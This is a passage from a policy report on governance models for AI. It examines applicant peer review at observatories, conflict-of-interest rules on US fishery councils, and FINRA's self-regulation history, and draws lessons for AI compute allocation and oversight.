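7. It compares each applicant's ranking with that list, and moves the applicant's own proposal up a few places if the two roughly agree.

For the sixth step, Merrifield and Saari use a Borda count. In a set of four proposals, the first gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. For the seventh step, they measure how many places each proposal in the reviewer's ranking is from its place in the combined list, and add up these distances. They divide the sum by the largest possible sum and subtract the result from 1 to get a quality score, Q, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an exactly reversed ranking.

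#### An example with five applicants

Suppose that A, B, C, D and E compete for two awards, and that each ranks the other four. If everyone is honest, A gets 12 points, B 8, C 7, D 3 and E none, so A and B win. C's honest ranking is A, B, D, E, but C has worked out that outscoring B would win an award, and puts B last. B drops to 6 points while C still has 7, so without a reward for good reviewing C would take B's award.

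Merrifield and Saari did not set the size of the reward. NSF, the US agency behind NAIRR, later limited it to about two places in the ranking, with a formula in its *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*. The full reward is twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the number of proposals. Here that is 2 × (12 − 1) ÷ 5, or 4.4 points, and each applicant receives that amount multiplied by Q.

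| Applicant | Ranking submitted | Points | Q | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 12 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 15.3 |
| B | A, C, D, E | 6 | 1 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| C | A, D, E, B | 7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| D | A, C, B, E | 4 | 1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| E | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

C's ranking puts B two places too low, and D and E each one place too high. These errors total four places out of a possible eight, so C gets half the bonus. B therefore wins the second award, and C gains nothing by cheating.

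The bonus fails if another reviewer colludes with C. Suppose E also puts B last and submits A, C, D, B. C now finishes second with 11.3 points, and B falls to fourth with 8.4. E's ranking matches the combined list exactly, so E earns the full bonus despite helping to rig the list, while A, who was honest, loses half. Two reviewers out of five can change the consensus that the formula uses as the correct ranking.

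Two cheats would have less power in a larger group but could still do harm. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) simulated the NSF version with 25 applicants, each reviewing seven proposals, and funding for 15 percent. The bonus deterred a lone borderline applicant from reversing a ranking to hurt the strongest competitors, but it was too weak to deter two applicants who colluded. The paper tested only some ways of cheating, so it did not show that honesty is always the best strategy.

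Even when everybody is honest, the bonus rewards a reviewer for marking down an unusual project that they think is brilliant but expect others to dislike. Merrifield and Saari thought this push towards "conservative mediocrity" was perhaps the greatest concern about their design. They suggested telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work, so that each would expect the others to do so.

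### Trials at NSF, Gemini and ESO

In October 2013, NSF tried the whole design, including the bonus, on 131 applications for research on sensors. *A radical change in peer review*, a summary of reporting in Science, described the reviews as apparently comparable in quality to NSF's usual ones. But NSF never published a report, according to Kerzendorf and colleagues, so there is no public evidence on whether the bonus worked in its one large trial with real money at stake.

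The Gemini Observatory tested peer ranking in 2014 on Canadian-led proposals that its regular panel was also judging. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between the two rankings, and agreement about the weakest proposals. The trial lacked the proposals that the panel rated highest. Applicants could decline to take part, and one reason they gave for declining was that they expected to get top priority anyway. Gemini later used distributed review for its Fast Turnaround programme, which can take up to 10 percent of the observatory's observing time.

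ESO ran a larger comparison in 2018, in which 172 applicants volunteered to review eight proposals each while the regular panels judged the same proposals. Of the proposals that the volunteers put in their top quarter, 37 percent were also in the panels' top quarter before the panels met. After the panels met, the overlap was 26 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

Panels don't agree much with each other either, so that result is weaker evidence against distributed review than it seems. When Kerzendorf and colleagues drew two separate groups of three reviewers from the volunteers, the groups agreed on only about 40 percent of the proposals in their top quarter. Earlier ESO data gave a similar figure for panel members before a meeting. The trial cannot show whether discussion made the panels' final choices better or only different.

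### ALMA's use of distributed review

ALMA has gone furthest in having applicants review each other's proposals. In 2019 it needed 158 panel members to review its proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 ALMA sent 1,497 of its proposals to 1,016 reviewers from the applicants' own teams. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals for every one their team had submitted. Since 2022, ALMA has used this method for all proposals except those for its largest programmes, which make up about 2 percent of the total.

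Carpenter and Corvillón compared the results with those of the old panels, using more than 20,000 proposals from 13 rounds. They looked at pairs of proposals that the same two people had reviewed, and counted how often the reviewers put them in the same order:

| Reviewers | How often two reviewers agreed on the order |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50 percent |
| Distributed review | 56 to 57 percent |
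| Panel members before their meeting | 56 to 57 percent |
| Panel members after their meeting | 63 to 71 percent |

Under distributed review, about a quarter of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. Panels hid much of this disagreement by sending applicants one agreed report. Overall, the two methods favoured similar kinds of proposals and a similar range of subjects. ALMA introduced anonymity at about the same time as distributed review, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

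Other observatories have adopted the method more cautiously. The Subaru Telescope in Hawaii recently used it for the first time, applying it to lower-priority "filler" proposals to reduce its panel's workload, according to *Prime Focus Spectrograph on the Subaru Telescope* (2026).

### Do applicants mark their rivals down?

None of these trials found clear signs that applicants ranked competitors strategically, but none was a good test of whether they would. At ESO, the volunteers' rankings had no effect on who got telescope time, so no one could gain by cheating.

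ALMA's rankings decide who gets telescope time. In 2021, reviewers declared 251 conflicts among 14,970 assignments. ALMA's staff rejected 59 of these declarations and told the reviewers to rank the proposals anyway. The reviewers did not give those proposals unusually good or bad ranks. This is mildly reassuring, but 59 is a small sample, and reviewers who volunteer a conflict are probably not the ones who would rank unfairly.

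Applicants also agreed with one another about as often as the old panel members did before their meetings. If many had been reversing their rankings, they should have agreed less. However, an applicant who moved one close rival from second place to sixth would hardly affect an average over thousands of reviews.

ALMA doesn't use Merrifield and Saari's bonus, which Donovan Meyer and colleagues feared could penalise honest differences of opinion. Its main protection against cheating is the number of applicants. Cheating is easy, but a reviewer gains little from it. Each proposal has ten reviewers, so one who unfairly moves it from first to last changes its average rank by only 0.9 of a place. That reviewer also sees just ten of about 1,600 competing proposals, and has to move another competitor up for every one they move down.

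### Hiding the applicants' names

Observatories have had clearer success against another kind of favouritism. Until 2018, reviewers for the Hubble Space Telescope knew who had written each proposal. Proposals led by women had a success rate of 19 percent, against 23 percent for those led by men, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020). *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014) traced much of the gap to the panels' discussions and found that changing the balance of men and women on a panel made no clear difference.

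In 2018 Hubble introduced dual-anonymous review, in which applicants and reviewers don't learn each other's identities. Women's success rate in that round was 8.7 percent and men's was 8.0 percent, the first time in 18 years that women had done better. One round proves little, and later accounts both report an improvement but differ on how much of the gap between men's and women's success rates remains. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) describes the gap as effectively gone, whereas *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) gives a remaining difference of 9.3 percent, apparently in men's favour.

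Anonymity may also have reduced the advantage of established applicants. At ALMA, astronomers who had applied in every round used to rank well above average, but their lead shrank after 2019. Carpenter and Corvillón attribute this mainly to anonymity, because the decline began when ALMA stopped identifying the lead applicant, two years before it introduced distributed review.

But reviewers who don't know whose proposal they are reading can't declare a conflict with its team. ALMA therefore uses software to check for shared team members, recent collaborators and people at the same institution before it assigns proposals. Anonymity also doesn't stop a reviewer from harming a rival, since the reviewer can recognize a competitor by a proposal to observe the same galaxy for the same reason.

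### Why AI developers are a harder case

Distributed review works at ALMA partly because each applicant has little influence on any other's chances. If four developers applied for a national supply of chips and each ranked the other three, each would provide a third of every rival's score, and an agreement between two of them could decide the result, as it did for C and E. Hiding names would be pointless, because everyone in the industry could guess who wanted 100,000 chips.

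The stakes would also be much higher for AI developers. ALMA divides about 4,300 hours a year among some 250 projects, or roughly 17 hours each, and a team that misses out can apply again the next year. A developer could find it worthwhile to lose two places in a ranking if that delayed a rival. ALMA's reviewers promise to keep proposals confidential and delete them afterwards, but that would be weak protection for a competitor's training plans.

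On a licensing body, developers would have to score each model against a standard instead of ranking the models, and a bonus for agreeing with the majority could do serious harm. If most developers wanted a lenient test, a developer that reported a danger would lose the bonus.

The method would suit public AI compute programmes better, at least where hundreds of small academic teams apply. Those programmes could also copy ALMA's automatic conflict checks, even if they don't ask applicants to review proposals.

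## US fishery councils whose members hold fishing interests

In the United States, people who fish for a living help decide how many fish the country may catch and who gets to catch them, even though a fisher who loses a share of the catch may have to sell the boat. Congress set up eight regional fishery management councils for this purpose in 1976, under what is now the Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act. They manage fishing from the edge of state waters out to 200 nautical miles from shore.

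### Who sits on the councils and why

*Regional Fishery Management Councils*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives the eight councils 114 voting members. The Secretary of Commerce appoints 72 of them. The rest are state fisheries officials and one regional director per council from the National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries), the federal agency that supervises the councils. For nearly all of the appointed seats, governors consult commercial and recreational fishing groups and submit at least three names per vacancy, and the Secretary chooses from those names. Appointees serve three-year terms, with a limit of three terms in a row.

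Each council writes management plans for the fisheries in its region. It sets annual catch limits, divides the catch among groups of fishers, and can restrict seasons, areas and gear. Its plans must meet ten national standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) explains. The first standard requires councils to prevent overfishing. The Secretary, acting through NOAA Fisheries, then approves or rejects each plan.

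NOAA Fisheries has rarely rejected much of what the councils propose. *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson, 2003) found that between 1980 and 2000 the agency partly rejected 62 of about 860 plans, amendments and annual specifications. Most of these rejections struck out a single measure, so the agency blocked about one measure in 250. That figure may understate the agency's influence, because its representative on a council can warn the other members that the agency is likely to reject a proposal.

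Financial interest is close to being a qualification for a seat. The law tells the Secretary to seek a "fair and balanced apportionment" of active participants in commercial and recreational fishing. Supporters of this arrangement argue that fishers know the business and the water, and that they are more likely to obey rules their colleagues helped to write, which matters because it is hard to police boats at sea. They also argue that fishers will protect the stocks their income depends on. (A stock is a population of fish that a council manages as a unit.)

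The last argument is the weakest. A boat owner with a loan to repay needs fish this year, and may never get to catch the fish left in the water now. Eagle and colleagues cite research that found people who share a resource usually avoid short-term sacrifices, especially when the science is uncertain. The other two arguments are good reasons to involve fishers, but not necessarily to give them a vote. On the Pacific coast, for example, industry representatives join outside scientists on panels that criticise the government's estimates of fish stocks.

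Congress does not seem to have weighed any of this carefully. Its main aim in 1976 was to push foreign fleets out of American waters, and Eagle and colleagues found only a handful of references to the councils in 1,200 pages of legislative history.

Every voting member swears to act as a trustee for "the greatest overall benefit of the Nation". But in Eagle and colleagues' survey, more than 90 percent of the appointed members said that they had been chosen to represent a particular sector of the fishing industry and that they did represent it.

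### When a member may not vote

Congress has required council members to disclose their fishing interests since 1986. For the next decade, members who had disclosed their interests could vote on matters of general concern, according to the Federal Register (1997). In 1996 Congress barred members from voting on any decision with a "significant and predictable effect" on an interest they had disclosed.

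The detailed rule is section 600.235 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Council Membership*. A briefing for members by the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2024) reduces it to four questions:

1. Is the council making a formal decision, such as approving a plan? Committee votes don't count.
2. Does the member have a financial interest in the affected fishery?
3. Is there a close causal link between the decision and that interest?
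4. Would the member receive an "expected and substantially disproportionate benefit"?

If the answer to any of these is no, the member may vote. The rule settles the fourth question with numerical thresholds rather than judgement. The answer is yes if the member has more than 10 percent of the harvest in the affected fishery or sector, has more than 10 percent of its marketing or processing, or fully or partly owns more than 10 percent of the vessels using the same type of gear. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, so a member with 9 percent of the harvest can vote on a rule that would double their income.

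Few members catch all their fish in their own name, so the rule also sets out how much of a company's catch counts as theirs:

| Member's tie | How much of the catch counts |
|---|---|
| Owns part of a company but doesn't work there | The percentage the member owns |
| Works for a company | All of that company's catch |
| Part-owns a company that owns part of a second one | The second company's catch, multiplied by both percentages |
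| Owns or works for a company with a parent that holds at least half of it | All of the parent's own catch |
| Owns or works for a company with a parent that holds less than half of it | None of the parent's own catch |
| Works for a trade association that doesn't itself fish, process or market | None of the catch of the association's members |
| Has a spouse who works for a company | All of it if the spouse's pay depends on the company's results, otherwise none |

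#### A member on either side of 10 percent

Suppose boats in one sector caught 10,000 tonnes last year. A council member owns 40 percent of company A but holds no job or office there. Company A caught 1,500 tonnes, and it owns half of company B, which caught 2,100.

- From company A, the member is credited with 40 percent of 1,500 tonnes, or 600.
- From company B, it is 40 percent of 50 percent of 2,100 tonnes, or 420.

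The total is 1,020 tonnes, or 10.2 percent of the harvest, so the member may not vote. If company B had caught 1,900 tonnes, its contribution would have been 380 tonnes and the total 980, or 9.8 percent. The member could then vote, with almost as much money at stake. If the member took a job at company A, all 1,500 tonnes of its catch would count, which is 15 percent of the harvest even without company B.

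The result also depends on how officials define the sector. If the decision affected only longline boats, including company A's, and those boats caught 4,000 tonnes in all, the member's 600 tonnes from company A would be 15 percent of the harvest. The rule also applies to each member separately. Six members with 9.8 percent each would together have about 59 percent of the harvest, and all six could vote to raise the catch limit.

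#### Who applies the rule

A government lawyer, chosen by NOAA's General Counsel, decides whether a member may vote. The lawyer works mainly from the member's public disclosure form and presumes it is correct. Any council member has ten days to ask the General Counsel to review the decision, and the General Counsel then has 30 days to rule. But the council's vote stands even if the General Counsel finds the lawyer was wrong.

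A member who loses the vote can still join the debate, and can state for the record how they would have voted.

Federal officials normally commit a crime if they take part in a matter in which they have a financial interest. Council members who file financial disclosure forms are exempt for their fishing interests, but not for other interests such as research contracts. In June 2023 the general conflict-of-interest rules barred John Gourley, a member of the Western Pacific council, from discussing or voting on catch limits for bottomfish in the Northern Mariana Islands, because his company had a government contract to collect data on that catch (NOAA Fisheries, *2023 Report to Congress on the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, 2024). A member who caught 9.8 percent of the same fish could have taken part in the discussion and voted.

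Gourley's recusal was the only one by a voting member that the eight councils reported that year, and it was unrelated to the 10 percent test. On the North Pacific council, where six of the seven appointees came from commercial fishing, government lawyers checked ten decisions and cleared every appointee to vote on all of them. When Eagle and colleagues had earlier asked the agency for records of every formal recusal since 1997, it could document only two, although survey respondents mentioned a few informal ones.

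The number can be small even when the lawyers apply the test strictly, because the test is meant to catch only members who stand to gain more than others in the same sector. An interest that the whole sector shares doesn't count. A 10 percent limit would work very differently in AI. A few companies own most of the computing power, so the limit could exclude the largest developers from nearly every vote and leave the decision to their smaller competitors.

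In 2013 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that NOAA strengthen its guidance on members' financial disclosures. NOAA Fisheries amended the rule in 2020 to make the calculations more consistent. Both steps improved the measurement of members' interests without lowering the threshold.

### Do councils full of fishers allow too much fishing?

People with fishing interests have held most of the councils' appointed seats for decades. In *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*, Okey (2003) calculated that between 1990 and 2001 commercial fishing had 49 percent of these seats, recreational fishing 33 percent and everyone else 17 percent. According to NOAA Fisheries, in 2023 commercial and recreational fishing each had 28 seats (39 percent) and everyone else had 16 (22 percent). Recreational fishers have gained more from commercial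 fishing's smaller share than scientists or conservationists.

Okey blames the dominance of fishing interests for much of the failure of fisheries management. Dovell (2018) notes in *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils* that other scholars often give the same explanation. To test this explanation, the table compares each council's membership in 2002 with the condition of its major stocks, using Eagle and colleagues' figures. It leaves out stocks whose condition was unknown and those that two councils managed together. A stock is overfished when its population has fallen too low.

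| Council | Appointees representing fishing, 2002 | Major stocks that were overfished |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 11 of 12 | 10 of 27 |
| Gulf of Mexico | 10 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| South Atlantic | 6 of 7 | 8 of 18 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 11 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Caribbean | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Pacific | 6 of 8 | 7 of 35 |
| Western Pacific | 6 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| North Pacific | 5 of 7 | 0 of 29 |

The councils with the highest proportions of fishing representatives mostly had the worst records, which appears to support Okey. But the South Atlantic council had only one more fishing representative among its seven appointees than the North Pacific council had. One seat is very unlikely to explain why the South Atlantic had eight overfished stocks and the North Pacific had none. By 2021 fishing representatives held all seven appointed seats on the North Pacific council.

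Eagle and colleagues offer better explanations for the North Pacific's success. The council rarely or never set a catch limit above its scientists' advice, and it capped the total catch of groundfish in the Bering Sea at two million tonnes even when scientists would have allowed more. It required vessels longer than 60 feet to carry independent observers at the industry's expense. The council also had an unusual start, because foreign fleets did most of the fishing off Alaska until the late 1980s. American fishers wanted strict limits that would leave more fish for them later, and members found it much easier to vote for restraint because the limits fell mostly on foreign fleets.

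The North Pacific council's record had flaws. Nobody knew whether 21 of the region's 50 major stocks were overfished, and critics blamed the council for the decline of valuable crab fisheries.

Okey proposed an experiment in which the law would fix the share of seats for the general public, so researchers could see whether management improved. Without such an experiment, the evidence that membership causes overfishing is suggestive at best. Eagle and colleagues' study is also limited because the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for ocean conservation, initiated and paid for it, and because only 24 percent of the Gulf council's voting members answered the survey. Even so, about a third of all respondents said they had at least once thought it unfair for a colleague with a financial interest to take part in a decision.

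#### How the Gulf council set its mackerel quota

One case in Eagle and colleagues' study shows more clearly how members' interests can affect a catch limit. In 1992 the Gulf of Mexico council had to set a quota for king mackerel, which were already overfished. Federal scientists recommended about 5 million pounds and no more than 6.1 million, and the council's own mackerel committee recommended 6.1 million. Recreational fishers received 68 percent of the quota under a long-standing policy, which would have been about 4.2 million pounds.

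The council controlled recreational fishing by limiting how many fish each person could keep per trip. At ten pounds a fish and about 280,000 trips, 4.2 million pounds came to 1.5 fish per trip. The limit had to be a whole number, so the council would have needed to cut it from three fish to one. Many members didn't want to go below two.

Allowing two fish per trip required well over 5 million pounds. Taking the difference from commercial fishers would have changed the traditional split, so the council raised the total quota to 7.8 million pounds. The federal agency's representative voted against the increase, arguing that it violated the Act, but the agency's regional administrator later approved it.

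Fishers caught 9.8 million pounds, and the council was only partly responsible. It chose to exceed the scientists' upper limit by 1.7 million pounds, and later recommended reopening part of the commercial fishery for another 259,000 pounds. Most of the remaining excess came from fishers catching more than the council had planned for. Eagle and colleagues write that the council "allowed" the full 9.8 million, which does not distinguish a bad decision from a failure to control the catch.

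The 10 percent rule did not yet exist, but it would probably have changed little. The catch was spread over hundreds of thousands of recreational trips, so few people could have had a tenth of it. The rule also would not have disqualified members who wanted to spare a whole group of fishers.

### The 2006 limit on the councils' discretion

In December 2006, Congress passed a law to address this problem. A council must now set annual catch limits no higher than those recommended by its scientific and statistical committee or by a formal peer review. The law also required measures to prevent or correct overruns, such as closing a season early or cutting the next year's limit. Most fisheries had to comply by 2011. Under this law, the Gulf council could not have set its quota of 7.8 million pounds if its scientific committee had recommended no more than 6.1 million.

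NOAA's annual reports show how the stocks have changed. They distinguish stocks that are overfished from those subject to overfishing, where boats are now taking fish too fast. The figures for 2002 come from Eagle and colleagues, who used the same series of reports.

| Year | Assessed stocks subject to overfishing | Assessed stocks that were overfished |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 24 percent | 36 percent |
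| 2007 | 17 percent | 24 percent |
| 2012 | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 2023 | 6 percent | 18 percent |

The fall in overfishing after 2007 is consistent with the scientific limit having worked, because a lower quota reduces the rate of fishing almost at once, but the improvement began before the limit existed. Congress had told councils in 1996 to rebuild overfished stocks, usually within ten years. In some fisheries the government bought out surplus boats or gave fishers individual quotas, which reduced the race to catch fish first. The list of assessed stocks also changed over the period, and the councils write the definitions of "overfished" that the agency must use.

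The new law applied to all eight councils at once, so none could serve as a comparison. The limit probably helped most where councils had been ignoring scientific advice, but the national figures don't show its effect separately from the others.

The share of overfished stocks has hardly changed since 2012. A population can take many years to recover, and fishing is not always the cause of a decline. Billions of snow crabs disappeared from the Bering Sea after a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019, despite the North Pacific council's restraint. Government scientists attributed the collapse mainly to the heat.

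### Letting scientists set the total and fishers divide it

In 1986 a group of experts advising the head of NOAA recommended separating these two decisions, with the agency setting the maximum catch and the councils dividing it. Eagle and colleagues wanted Congress to make this change. In the 2006 law, Congress instead let the councils keep setting catch limits, but only up to a maximum that scientists recommend.

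The mackerel case shows why the separation matters. When the council could raise the total, it gave recreational fishers 5.3 million pounds and commercial fishers more as well. If the total had been fixed at 6.1 million, giving recreational fishers 5.3 million would have left commercial fishers with 0.8 million instead of about 1.9 million, and the commercial members would surely have objected. Members who share an interest in a larger total have opposing interests once it is fixed, which gives them good reason to question one another's claims. The budget usually fixes a compute allocation board's total in advance, so its members have opposing interests from the start.

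Separation can work without a change in the law. Alaska's state fisheries board, which includes people from the industry, has the legal power both to set the total catch and to divide it, but it almost always accepts the total recommended by the state's Department of Fish and Game. However, a custom is easier to abandon than a law, and a board is most likely to abandon it in a bad year, when the scientists' figure is low.

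Interested members still have some influence over the total, because each council appoints its own scientific committee. By law the committee's members must be government employees, academics or independent experts, and they must disclose their financial interests. The 10 percent voting rule doesn't apply to them. Some committees are stricter in practice. On the Pacific council's committee, scientists recused themselves 13 times in 2023 because they had worked on the analysis under review or supervised people who had.

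A council also decides how much risk of overfishing to accept. Every catch limit carries some risk because estimates of fish populations are uncertain. Federal guidelines let the council accept up to a 50 percent chance of overfishing, and its scientists then calculate the catch that matches the chosen risk. This arrangement is reasonable in principle, since science alone can't determine how much risk the public should accept, but the council may consist largely of people who would profit from a higher limit.

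One member told Eagle and colleagues that, when a council divides the catch, a sector could put another at a disadvantage by building a coalition on the council. People without a seat, such as newcomers, are in the weakest position. The law requires a fair division and forbids anyone to acquire an excessive share. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Gulf and South Atlantic councils document how they review the split between commercial and recreational fishers, which would at least let outsiders check the reasoning. Groups still compete for council seats. A bill before Congress in 2026 would reserve voting seats on the North Pacific council for particular sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act (MSA)* (2026).

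The scientists also need money for surveys and staff. In May 2025 the Council Coordination Committee (2025), made up of the leaders of the eight councils, told a member of Congress that cuts at NOAA had already affected the councils' ability to manage fisheries sustainably. With fewer surveys, a scientific committee has to rely on older data. It can then allow for the uncertainty by recommending a lower catch, which fishers will resent, or keep the old figure and risk overfishing.

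## FINRA and the US securities industry's self-regulation

The fishery councils are public bodies, though many of their members have private interests. The US securities industry goes further and regulates itself through FINRA, the private non-profit that Hassabis, Google and the Treasury all took as a model for AI in 2026. FINRA can fine or expel brokerages, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which the SEC censured in 1996 for failing to police its most powerful members.

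### How FINRA works

Almost any broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for its customers or for itself) has to join FINRA if it serves the public. FINRA counts more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Congress made membership generally compulsory only in 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026).

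Members pay FINRA's costs through fees. A firm can't leave without giving up most of its business, so it gains little by threatening to withhold its fees over a rule it dislikes.

FINRA and the SEC divide the work as follows:

| Matter | What FINRA does | What the SEC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Drafts them | Approve, reject, change or delete them |
| Fees | Sets them, usually with immediate effect | Suspend a new fee within 60 days |
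| Inspections | Examines member firms | Examine the same firms, and FINRA itself |
| Penalties | Decides the charge and the penalty | Cancel or reduce the penalty on appeal |
| Cases not brought | Decides to leave a firm alone | Bring its own case, if it learns of the matter |

The SEC rarely uses its power to edit a rule, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) examined about 33,000 SEC filings in the government's official journal and found that the SEC had made the vast majority on behalf of self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA and the stock exchanges. Many were routine, but an agency with that many rules to read will probably miss some problems.

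InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes how FINRA disciplined Eric Smith, who controlled a company that owned a brokerage. Smith directed the brokerage's staff to sell bonds using documents he had prepared. The documents for the last offering contained false or misleading statements, and four investors put in $130,000. FINRA learned of this through a routine inspection and investor complaints. It ordered Smith to repay the money and barred him from working with any member firm.

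Someone in Smith's position can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Smith argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument because he controlled a member firm.

Public governors hold 12 of the 23 seats on FINRA's board, industry governors hold 10, and the chief executive holds the last. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the biggest firms can't take them all. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a firm in the industry. The chair, however, can come from the industry. In May 2026 the chairman was Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA (2026).

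### Why Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths

Congress authorised associations of securities dealers to regulate themselves in 1938, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work the next year. In the 1970s the NASD set up the Nasdaq stock market, so it owned a market and policed the dealers who made money there.

A Nasdaq dealer posted a price at which it would buy a stock and a higher price at which it would sell. The dealer earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents, so competition could narrow the spread to 12.5 cents if dealers used every eighth. If they avoided the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the dealers' price and immediately sold them back would then lose at least $250, rather than as little as $125.

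Finance professors Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. Neither the amount of trading nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain the pattern, which raised the question of whether dealers had an unspoken agreement to avoid them.

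National newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50 percent. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) argued that the missing quotes resulted from the way brokers routed orders. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who promised to match the best price anyone was offering. A dealer who quoted a better price might therefore win few extra orders, and spreads could stay wide without an agreement. This practice may well have contributed, but it did not disappear on May 27, when spreads in four stocks narrowed almost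 overnight.

Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied companies that moved their shares from Nasdaq to another exchange. Spreads immediately fell sharply if Nasdaq dealers had avoided odd eighths in the stock, but not if they had used them. This is consistent with collusion, but the move also ended the arrangements Godek blamed. Barclay disclosed that he was consulting for investors who were suing the dealers.

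The Justice Department had better evidence than any study of prices, because many firms recorded their traders' telephone calls. In some calls, traders who had narrowed a spread came under pressure from other traders to widen it again. The department settled with 24 firms in July 1996. They admitted nothing but agreed to have samples of their traders' calls recorded and checked. Dealers also paid investors about $1 billion to settle a private lawsuit.

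### What the SEC found at the NASD

The SEC's own report, published in August 1996, found that NASD officials had seen signs of the pricing convention well before the professors did and had not properly investigated. The NASD had also been lenient with dealers who reported trades late or refused to trade at the prices they had posted.

The NASD was much tougher on some of the dealers' opponents. Nasdaq had a system that automatically carried out small orders at a dealer's posted price. A few small firms specialised in using it before slow dealers had updated their prices, and the dealers lost money. The SEC found that the NASD pursued these firms aggressively and obstructed membership applications from similar firms.

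This history casts doubt on one argument for an AI version. Thomas expects an AI body to enforce its rules partly because its members would want their rivals scrutinised. The NASD's members got the scrutiny of their rivals that they wanted, but those rivals were small firms with little influence, and the dealers who were overcharging the public escaped.

The dealers' influence came largely through committees. Committees of people from member firms decided whether the NASD's staff could file a disciplinary complaint, and dealers were prominent on the committees that shaped trading rules. Recusing one dealer from one case would not have solved the problem, because the dealers shared an interest in wide spreads.

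The case comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Investigators could demand recordings and internal documents, which showed what dealers and officials had done and why. But the investigation began only after outsiders noticed a pattern in prices that anyone could obtain. Under Google's plan for an AI body, audit reports would be confidential, and an outside researcher would have nothing comparable to study.

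### The reforms

In November 1994 the NASD asked Warren Rudman, a former senator, to lead a committee on its structure. In September 1995 the committee advised the NASD to separate its regulatory work from the running of Nasdaq and to give people from outside the industry more seats. The NASD created a regulatory subsidiary the following year.

Its settlement with the SEC went further. Among other things, the NASD agreed to:

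- fill at least half the seats on its board and important committees with people from outside the industry;
- let its staff decide whom to investigate and charge;
- have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases;
- spend another $100 million over five years on enforcement and monitoring.

The second of these may have mattered most. A board meets a few times a year and sees only what others bring to it, whereas the staff choose among hundreds of possible cases. Adding a public governor won't help if members can stop a complaint before it reaches the board.

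The SEC also required dealers, from January 1997, to display a customer's order if it offered a better price than their own, which let investors compete with dealers. Some of the old behaviour still seems to have survived. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) compared quotes that named the dealer with anonymous quotes on electronic networks, and found that the anonymous quotes used odd price steps more often. They argue that dealers could harass a named competitor that narrowed a spread, or refuse to trade with it.

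The NASD began selling Nasdaq in 2000. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokerages, and the combined organisation took the name FINRA.

### FINRA's record since 2007

FINRA punishes its members, including big ones. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million in compensation. But penalties don't measure how much misconduct a regulator missed.

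Two of the largest frauds in US history came to light soon after FINRA's creation. Allen Stanford's group sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a member firm. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA or the NASD credible warnings about Stanford. Staff did not fully investigate these warnings, in part because they were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities. Bernard Madoff, once a prominent figure at the NASD, also ran a member firm. His fraud was in his advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate, but the committee found that examiners had seen facts they should have pursued.

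The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992 but never uncovered the fraud. These cases show that FINRA missed serious warnings, but not that a government agency without industry governors would have caught them.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

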